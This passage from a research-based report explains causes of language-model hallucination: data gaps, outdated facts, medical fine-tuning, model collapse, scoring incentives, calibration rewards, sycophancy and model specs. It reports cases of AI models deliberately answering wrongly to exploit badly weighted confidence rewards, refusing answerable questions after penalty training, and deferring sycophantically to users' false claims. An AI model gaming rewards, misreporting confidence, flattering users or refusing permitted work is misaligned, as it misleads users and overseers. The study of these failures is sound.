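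Even a rough comparison is hard to find for other languages. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) tested 17 models on 827 questions in Arabic and found problems with cultural understanding and linguistic reasoning as well as factual errors. They chose many of the questions because models had already got them wrong, so the test's error rates are not typical of Arabic use and cannot be compared with rates in English.

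Uneven coverage also causes problems within one language. Artsi and colleagues give the example of "OD", which on a prescription means "once daily" in Britain and "right eye" in North America. They also describe a test of older models on more than 27,000 medical billing and diagnosis codes. GPT-4, the best of them, produced the exact code for 34 to 50 per cent of entries, depending on the coding system. Models did better on short and common codes. This fits the singleton argument, although long codes are also harder to reproduce.

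### Facts that change

Some training text was accurate when written but is now wrong. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national advice on preventive care, recommended daily low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties with a raised risk of heart disease. In 2022 it advised against starting aspirin for this purpose at 60 or older, and made it an individual decision for those aged 40 to 59. Pages explaining the earlier advice stayed online, so the training data for a model trained in 2023 would include years of articles based on the old guidance and a few months of articles based on the new.

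A model can give an outdated fact even when its training data include the current one. *Set the Clock* (Zhao et al., 2024) found that Llama 2 models, whose pretraining text ran into 2022, mostly answered questions with facts that had been current around 2019. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) looked for the reason in the training data and found that newly gathered web data contain a good deal of old material, and that the software that removes duplicates misses many near-copies. A developer's announced "knowledge cutoff" is therefore the date of the latest text, and what the model treats as current on a given subject may be considerably older.

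Outdated facts are harder to catch than guessed birthdays, to which the model assigns low probabilities. The training data can contain thousands of copies of an outdated recommendation, so the model can confidently give the same wrong answer on every attempt. Adding parameters doesn't help much. *FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) tested models on 600 questions, and models of every size struggled with the ones about facts that change often.

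Developers have to rely on the system prompt or retrieval for anything that happened after they collected the training text, and both leave the old associations in place inside the model.

### Adding medical text

Many developers have trained general models further on research papers, clinical guidelines or exam questions, often with disappointing results. They reasoned that if gaps in the data cause errors, more medical text should make a model better at medicine.

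*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The general models gave hallucination-free answers in a median 76.6 per cent of cases, and the medical models in 51.3 per cent. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6 per cent, and more than 97 per cent when prompted to reason step by step. Google's medical model MedGemma scored between 28.6 and 61.9 per cent. Physicians traced 64 to 72 per cent of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events. On that evidence, supplying more medical facts would not correct most of these errors.

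The study concludes that safety comes from broad pretraining and strong reasoning rather than narrow specialisation. But the two groups of models differed in more than their medical training. An earlier version of the study compared medical models such as MedAlpaca, which has 13 billion parameters and is based on an early Llama model, with OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0. Those general systems were far more capable to begin with, so a 25-point gap between such groups could exist even if the medical text had helped.

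Model size explains part of the difference in accuracy. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions about scans, heart traces and tissue slides. MedGemma scored 27.0 per cent with 4 billion parameters and 57.1 per cent with 27 billion. Qwen3-VL, a general model the same size as the smaller MedGemma, scored 64.2 per cent. Much of its lead over the smaller MedGemma came from questions with a false assumption built in, on which Qwen3-VL scored 74.8 per cent and MedGemma 2.4 per cent. On straightforward questions, the scores were 64.8 and 51.2 per cent. This would fit a loss of resistance to misleading questions during specialist training better than a lack of medical knowledge. However, the two models come from different families and may have differed in this resistance before either saw any specialist data.

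The age of the underlying model may also affect error rates. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports error rates of 45 to 57 per cent for three medical models with 7 billion parameters, and 21 per cent for the general Llama-3.1-8B. The models are nearly equal in size, but the medical ones were built on the original Llama, Llama 2 and an early Mistral model, all older than Llama 3.1.

The fairest test of a medical model compares it with the model it was made from. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) did this for ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, choosing the best prompt for each model separately because a prompt that suits one can handicap another. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical version did significantly better in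 26.7 per cent of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7 per cent, and tied in the rest. When the researchers also trained both versions on the test tasks, the medical versions had an average advantage of 1.6 per cent in accuracy on medical knowledge questions and none on clinical notes.

The two models in each pair are the same size and age, so neither factor can explain these results. However, the results measure multiple-choice accuracy, not how often a model invents things in free text. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. It examined a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, which did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. The extra training had put too much weight on a few components that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising the model's internal knowledge.

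More recent medical models look better. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six of them, excluding older ones as badly outdated, and found gains over their general counterparts on most of its health datasets. One comparison is uneven, because Baichuan-M2 reasons before it answers and the model it came from does not. Still, the claim that medical training makes models worse now looks too strong. Early attempts often added little to models that had probably been trained on much of the same medical literature already, while newer ones seem to help. The 25-point gap reflects which models developers chose to specialise more than the effect of medical text.

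### Teaching a finished model new facts

Specialist training can also go wrong when it introduces facts that were missing from the model's earlier training. Suppose a hospital wants its chatbot to know about a drug approved last month, so it fine-tunes the model, training it further on a small set of example questions and answers. These examples train the model to give answers about the drug that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

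Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning a model on new facts affects its use of what it already knows. They varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model, then gave it questions to answer from memory. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than examples that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion. They concluded that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, while fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it.

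The timing result suggests a partial remedy. If the model learns the new facts late in training and the harm comes with them, stopping early should avoid much of the harm. The model would also lack most of the new facts, which were the hospital's reason for fine-tuning.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises later research on how the damage spreads. One study found that when a fine-tuned model is given an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers it learned for unfamiliar examples. If those answers were confident names and dates, it produces a confident name or date. Another study found that the newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. In the hospital's case, the new drug's name might appear in answers about conditions it doesn't treat.

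Fine-tuning can still help with a specialised job. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) cites versions of Llama 2 adapted for chip design that were about 20 per cent more accurate on chip-design tasks than the originals. However, a developer who measures only the improvement on the specialised tasks can miss other answers that fine-tuning has made worse.

### Text written by models

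Chatbots now write some of the web pages that developers collect for the next training set. Artsi and colleagues cite a warning that this loop could entrench biases and lower performance over time. Developers also train models on model-written text deliberately, as Anthropic does with Claude.

When models are trained only on the output of earlier models, sampling alone removes rare facts, even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose a model has learned a collection of a million statements and writes each one as often as it appears there. If the model writes a million statements of its own, a fact that appeared once in the original has a chance of (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent, of being left out. If the next model is trained only on those statements, a missing fact can't come back, because it is absent from all later training data. Among facts that appeared once in the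 original, the expected loss rises to 53 per cent after two rounds and about 84 per cent after ten. Common facts survive, so the loss falls on the rare knowledge that models already handle worst.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports this kind of decline in practice. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on the first one's output, and continued for several generations. Later models lost the less common kinds of text and began to produce errors of their own. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church-building with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10 per cent of the original human text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

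Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the alarming results depend on discarding the old data. They analysed linear regression, a simple case, with some random error added in each round. If each round's output replaces the previous data, the total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the output is instead added to the original data and all earlier outputs, the output from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool, and it contributes only about 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first round's. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model, however many rounds follow. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same difference between replacing and accumulating data.

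Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay up. The decline that Shumailov and colleagues found is therefore real, but developers can avoid it by keeping human text. If the toy collection above kept its original million statements, a rare fact would never vanish from it, although after ten rounds those statements would make up only an eleventh of the collection.

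These experiments measure how well models predict text or how closely they match the original data, not how often they state falsehoods. Keeping human text in the training data also doesn't remove errors from earlier models that are already online. If a chatbot's invented dosage ends up on a health website, the next model is trained on it like any other false page.

### Gains from filtering and correction

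Developers already discard most of the web pages they collect. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo and colleagues (2024) tested stricter selection. They had a language model rate several hundred thousand pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to keep only the higher-scoring pages of a very large web collection. Small models trained on the selected pages scored 37 per cent on MMLU, compared with 33 per cent for models trained on the same amount of text without this selection. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57 and 46 per cent.

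That is a substantial gain from choosing different pages, but both tests are multiple-choice exams. A model can know more and still guess just as readily when it doesn't know an answer. A filter for educational style also won't reliably catch a well-written page that is false or out of date, and no filter can add Icelandic text that the collection never had.

The bushfire experiment provides direct evidence that correcting false text reduces false answers. Tian and Rizoiu trained some of the models on corrected versions of the same Facebook posts, in the same positions and with the same amount of text. Three of the 36 answers from those models asserted arson arrests, compared with 15 of 36 from the models trained on the original posts. However, developers sorting through billions of pages do not know exactly which ones are wrong, as the researchers did.

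Correcting a model after training worked less well. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them further on the true ones. The models again answered direct questions correctly, but their decisions in the card game did not recover. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text weakened a planted behaviour only slowly.

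## How do training rewards teach a model to guess or to admit ignorance?

Even carefully corrected training text leaves gaps. When a question falls into one, a model can guess or say it doesn't know. Post-training strongly influences which it does, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how developers score wrong answers and "I don't know".

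### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and picks a date at random. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so over 1,000 such questions the model would score about three points on average and make about 997 false statements. A model that answers "I don't know" every time would score zero and rank lower.

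Kalai and colleagues prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both earn zero, a model's best guess scores higher on average than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A question has a finite number of possible answers and the grader accepts at least one of them, so at least one answer must have some chance of being right. Giving that answer therefore earns more than zero on average.

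The remedy is to charge for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −L. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average:

p − L(1 − p)

The expected score from guessing is above zero when p is greater than the correctness threshold, t = L/(1 + L). With no penalty (L = 0), the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. The threshold rises to 50 per cent with a penalty of 1 point, 75 per cent with 3 points and 90 per cent with 9 points.

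Suppose a chatbot has an 80 per cent chance of being right about how to time ibuprofen with coated aspirin. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, answering earns 0.6 points on average. If an error loses 3 points, the average falls to 0.2. If an error loses 9, answering loses 1 point on average, so the chatbot should say that it doesn't know, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

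C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 for automatic recognition systems, and many school exams similarly deduct marks for wrong answers. The difficulty for a chatbot is choosing L, the penalty for a wrong answer. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but any penalty above zero fits that ranking, so the confidence threshold for answering could be 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

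Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that one, WildBench, may favour bluffing. A language model marks replies to real users out of ten, following instructions that suggest 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors. Benchmarks affect even models that never train on them, because developers use the scores to choose data, designs and the version they release. The review establishes this incentive but does not measure how strongly developers respond to it, and it is unknown how much of today's hallucination results from it.

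### A safer system with a lower score

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how a simple method of reducing errors affects a model's score. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then compared its two answers. If they agreed, the system gave the first answer, and if they conflicted, it abstained. This method doesn't catch a falsehood that the model repeats in both answers.

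The published results give each system's accuracy (the share of right answers) and its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones). Gemini scored 0.71 and 0.43, so about 28 per cent of its answers were wrong. The other figures for wrong answers below come from the same subtraction.

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
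|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the check, Gemini abstained on about 30 per cent of the questions, up from 1 per cent. The answers it did give were right 87 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent. But its accuracy, the share of all questions it answered correctly, fell by ten points, and developers often advertise that figure for SimpleQA. The other three models also lost accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check for all four.

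The penalty also changes the models' ranking. Claude came last on accuracy, 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok, partly because it abstained on about a third of the questions without being told to. With a one-point penalty, it moved ahead of both. The researchers warn that they used default settings and did not equalise costs, so these figures are a poor guide to which model is best.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model told that "abstaining earns 50 per cent credit" has a reason to abstain when unsure, whereas "only correct answers count" gives it a reason to guess. Under a stated one-point penalty, Grok's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Adding the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty, Gemini's accuracy was 73 per cent with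 the check and 71 per cent without it.

Part of the reversal at zero penalty comes from a change in how the check worked. The instructions there prohibited abstaining, so when the model's two answers conflicted, it selected the better one.

A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models avoids this problem. When the prompt didn't state how answers would be scored, o4-mini got 20.6 per cent of the questions right and 76.8 per cent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and only 20.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on the rest. When both were told to always guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini 20.2 per cent, but GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers rose to 76.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first more because it abstained than because it knew less.

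Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer did not stop them from guessing too often when the penalty was high. They abstained more as it rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero without the check, worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question. They still answered many questions on which their chance of being right was well below the 75 or 90 per cent those penalties required.

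Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. The person with the sore back will not specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer, so the chatbot has to judge the stakes from the question. The scoring also does not account for hedged replies such as "I would guess eight hours, but check with a pharmacist", which are often the most useful.

### Abstention after each stage of training

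If the scoring argument is right, training on correctness alone should make models less likely to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight. The benchmark counts such a request as abstention, along with caveats and plain admissions of ignorance.

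Most of the models struggled on most of the datasets. Size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. On one set of medical questions with missing details, some models almost never abstained.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of each stage of post-training using Tülu 3, an open series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers, and the second trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Both stages improved abstention on most types of question. The third stage, which uses reinforcement learning with automatic rewards for correct mathematics and for following checkable instructions, made abstention worse.

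Questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, were an exception, as abstention on them dropped sharply in the first stage. The researchers suspect that the example answers covered few such questions, which would be a fault in the data rather than the reward.

They also compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning versions abstained 24 per cent less on average, even in mathematics and science. Raising one reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed level or fell. The model often expressed doubt in its written reasoning but then gave a firm answer, sometimes after inventing the missing number.

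This comparison is less direct evidence about rewards than the Tülu results, because both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions from other models rather than through their own reinforcement learning. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the language model that judged the replies agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. The pattern still fits the scoring argument well, because a reward for verified answers gives a model no credit for asking for the dog's weight.

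### Two meanings of calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that post-training also harms calibration, even when it improves accuracy. They cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, described earlier, so the claim is less certain for current models. They found no calibration results in the public reports they checked for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

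Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated. The two papers don't conflict, because Kalai and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that a model's output matches its training text, and a model loses that match when it learns to abstain instead of guessing.

A model can therefore improve when its output stops matching the training text. But when its confidence stops matching its correctness, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe, it loses the information it needs to abstain well. Users also see only the model's words, not its internal probabilities, and one can be well calibrated when the other is not.

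Good calibration in this second sense doesn't prevent false statements either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, report 0 per cent confidence each time and have no calibration error. To prevent the false statements, a person or program has to withhold answers when the reported confidence is low.

### Rewards for honest confidence

If rewards for correctness alone teach overconfidence, a different reward should teach something else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer followed by a confidence q between 0 and 1. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its reward is:

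R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one given with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer given with only 10 per cent confidence earns −0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model maximises its reward for any given answer by stating the true probability. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right, reporting 30 per cent earns 0.09 on average, while claiming 90 per cent loses 0.27.

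Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from multiple paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers.

| Test | Measure | Reward for correctness only | RLCR |
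|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, averaged | Accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |

A separate run on mathematics gave a similar result. Accuracy was almost equal, but calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness-only reward. On the six other datasets, the model's calibration error was 0.40 before any of this training, so rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse.

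The study also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions like those in training, the correctness-only model scored 0.50, so its stated confidence did not help identify its errors. The model trained with RLCR scored 0.69, so its confidence was useful but far from perfect. Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward.

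These results are encouraging for a small change to the training, but they have clear limits. An average gap of 21 points on unfamiliar material is large, and Damani and colleagues found that the model could still give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. They tested only one small model, which is now old.

If such a reward is badly designed, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Suppose a developer doubles the weight on the confidence term, so that the reward becomes c − 2(q − c)². An honest attempt with a 40 per cent chance of success then scores −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. Tan and colleagues prove that a weight of 1 or less removes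 this incentive, and they observed models exploiting badly designed rewards on real datasets.

They also show how confidence rewards relate to error penalties. If a model faces the same question under every possible threshold t and answers only where t is below its stated confidence, adding up its scores with weight 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward. One round of training can therefore prepare a model for any threshold a developer later chooses.

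However, that weighting favours low thresholds, which is a drawback where safety is at stake. If a model's stated confidence is 99 per cent but only 90 per cent of its answers are right, it loses less than one hundredth of a point, although its error rate is ten times what that confidence implies. Tan and colleagues describe other rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. In their experiments, these tended to produce more cautious models.

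### Rewards that teach a model to refuse everything

A more obvious approach is to penalize errors directly in training, with 1 point for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An ideal decision-maker scored this way would use the threshold derived above. But *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained in small steps can end up abstaining on every question, including those it can answer.

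If a model would lose points on average by answering every question, training lowers its probability of answering. The same parameters govern that decision for many questions, so training the model not to answer hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. Once it rarely answers, it rarely earns the points that would raise that probability again. If s is the probability of answering, the corrective signal is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 0.5 but about 0.001 when s is 0.001.

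Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but this does not prevent the collapse because, as Che and colleagues prove, the penalty's pull shrinks by the same factor. The average reward climbs from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, so to a developer the training curve would look like steady improvement.

The researchers tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, using a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. The probability of answering fell just as quickly in a 7-billion-parameter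 version, which answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then resumed answering most of the easy questions.

A common training method can also change the penalty without the developer noticing. It samples several replies to the same question and rescales their rewards relative to one another. Once the model rarely answers, this rescaling cancels the size of the penalty, so the model trains as if an error lost 1 point, whatever L the developer chose. A developer who wanted a 90 per cent threshold for answering would get a 50 per cent threshold instead.

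Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, as RLCR does. The system withholds answers below the confidence threshold only when it is in use. Che and colleagues also advise giving correctness more weight than the confidence term. With equal weights, as in RLCR, the average reward for an honest report is p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This reward barely rises when p is close to zero, so the model earns almost no extra reward for getting slightly better at very hard questions. The 7-billion-parameter model trained their way answered 98 per cent of the test questions, with 94 per cent accuracy.

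Collapse is a risk under particular conditions, not the usual result of such training. Che and colleagues built their mixtures so that answering everything would lose points, and they tested one family of models on short factual questions. They mention two other projects that used a one-point penalty and reduced hallucination without runaway refusal, perhaps because those projects' training questions were easier for the model.

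In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) avoided collapse by penalising unnecessary refusals. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a set of questions, about 30 per cent of which had no answer as stated. On those, saying "I don't know" earned 0.3, and correctly explaining what was missing earned another 0.7. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1.

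The share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained rose from 9.4 to 68.1 per cent, and in 55.1 per cent of cases it also identified what was missing. Wrongful refusals of answerable questions rose only slightly, from 18.8 to 20.4 per cent, but reached 36.2 per cent when Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for them. The more cautious model was again less accurate. It answered 57.2 per cent of answerable questions correctly, compared with 67.5 per cent for a model trained without unanswerable questions, but that model abstained on only 4.4 per cent of unanswerable ones.

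This reward still favours guessing on any question that has an answer, because a wrong answer loses no points and "I don't know" loses one. It teaches a model to detect that the dog's weight is missing, but not to say when it cannot recall a drug interaction. Teaching that requires penalising errors or rewarding the model for reporting its confidence accurately.

### Approval as a reward

Many requests have no single answer that a program can check, so developers also rely on people's ratings. These ratings record preferences, and people can prefer a false answer. Suppose a user writes that taking ibuprofen just before aspirin is surely fine, and raters compare a reply that agrees with one that corrects the user. If 40 of 100 raters know that the drugs interact and choose the correction, while the other 60 choose the friendlier reply without realizing it is false, training will make the model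 more likely to agree.

Sycophancy is agreeing with users' stated views even when they are wrong. *Helpful, harmless, honest*, a critique of training on human feedback, describes it as excessive helpfulness, because a reply seems more helpful when it assumes the user is right. It cites an experiment in which models did much worse at simple arithmetic after a user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446. The models could do the sums, so the errors came from deferring to the user. In medicine, sycophancy can lead a chatbot to comply with a request based on a false premise.

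Developers also train chatbots to be friendly, partly because users like it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests whether a warmer style affects accuracy. The researchers collected real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. The set contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages, according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers then trained five models, from Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

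The warm models made more errors on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, from original error rates of between 4 and 35 per cent. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages for plain questions.

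A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives a health example. Most models confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model might call it "an interesting response" and entertain the idea.

The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what users revealed about themselves. It widened to 11.9 points when a message expressed sadness, was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. This pattern is troubling for health advice because people who ask about symptoms are often worried and may already have a wrong explanation in mind.

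Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in error rate only to 6.99 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, and the resulting error rates ranged from 13 points below those of the original models to 3 points above. So fine-tuning alone does not explain the errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

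Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed most of the damage.

The experiment shows that training a model to imitate a style that raters may well prefer can bring errors with it, even when nobody rewards the errors. Because it used no human ratings, it does not measure how much sycophancy comes from approval as a reward. Telling three of the models to be warm in the system prompt, without retraining them, could also cause losses. These were generally smaller and less consistent, but they reached 14 points in one model when users stated false beliefs.

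## How far can written rules and instructions make a model accurate?

In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, a system prompt instruction to be warm could make a model less accurate. Other instructions make models more accurate, and developers rely on them because rewriting a sentence costs far less than retraining. How much an instruction helps depends largely on why the model would otherwise be wrong.

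### Four sets of rules

| Rules | Who writes them | How they take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | The company that makes the model | Mostly through training |
| Usage policy | The company that makes the model | By binding the people who use the service |
| System prompt | The model's maker, or a business building on the model | As text the model reads before the conversation |
| User's instructions | The user | As text in the conversation |

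People easily confuse the two kinds of policy. After OpenAI updated its usage policies on 29 October 2025, posts on LinkedIn claimed that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule a level of authority to determine which one the model should follow when instructions conflict. Nobody can override the "root" rules, which include avoiding direct physical harm to people. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally the "guidelines", which context alone can override. A retrieved web page has no authority, so the model should ignore any instructions it contains. Mowshowitz (2026) compared this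 edition with the October 2026 edition in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's system prompt requires its chatbot to ask customers about other medicines, and a customer types "ibuprofen with aspirin, just yes or no". The pharmacy's instructions take priority over the customer's, so the chatbot should still ask. Without the pharmacy's instruction, the chatbot should give much more weight to the customer's wish for a one-word answer.

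OpenAI's 2025 rules against lying and against factual errors are only user-level defaults, which a developer or user can override with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company's chatbot may deflect when a user asks which model it runs on. The rule about expressing uncertainty is only a guideline, so a request for a one-line answer might unintentionally remove a caveat.

Anthropic's constitution also puts Anthropic first, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then users, but it treats honesty as close to an absolute rule. A business may have Claude withhold information but not deceive users against their interests.

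A model can also fail to follow its behaviour policy. OpenAI still warns in the October 2026 Spec that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. OpenAI gives several reasons in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and training can't cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI now uses a set of test scenarios to check compliance, which Guo and Wolfe describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). Complying with most of the rules doesn't make a reply accurate, since it can be polite, suitably hedged and still wrong.

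### Honesty, uncertainty and health in the policies

A passage of the October 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The Spec's value of care calls for models to follow relevant professional norms and do what Newsroom America calls "work people can rely on". Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and to convey exactly as much confidence as it has.

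OpenAI and Anthropic emphasize different things in their guidance on health. In 2025 OpenAI told its models to inform users "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", and to add a short disclaimer or a suggestion to seek qualified help. In its example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule. A good reply names that condition as the typical cause, lists others, and explains when to see a doctor. In its constitution, Anthropic puts more weight on the downsides of holding back, and asks for frank advice fitted to the person's situation instead of defensive caution.

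Neither approach settles when a model should answer and when it should admit that it doesn't know. OpenAI comes closest by ranking right answers above no answer, and no answer above wrong ones. The 2025 edition gives the full ranking, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

A model that can hedge needs two confidence thresholds, one for answering at all and one for answering without a hedge, and OpenAI's ranking of outcomes sets neither. Suppose a plain right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a plain wrong answer −3. These values are invented, but they follow OpenAI's order. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, hedging has a higher expected score than not answering when 0.8p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above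 about 56 per cent. A plain answer has a higher expected score than a hedged one when 0.2p is greater than 2(1 − p), which means p is above about 91 per cent. If hedged and plain wrong answers lose 4 and 9 points instead, the thresholds rise to about 83 and 96 per cent. A chatbot that is 70 per cent sure of its answer about coated aspirin should therefore hedge under the first set of values and not answer under the second, although both sets fit the ranking.

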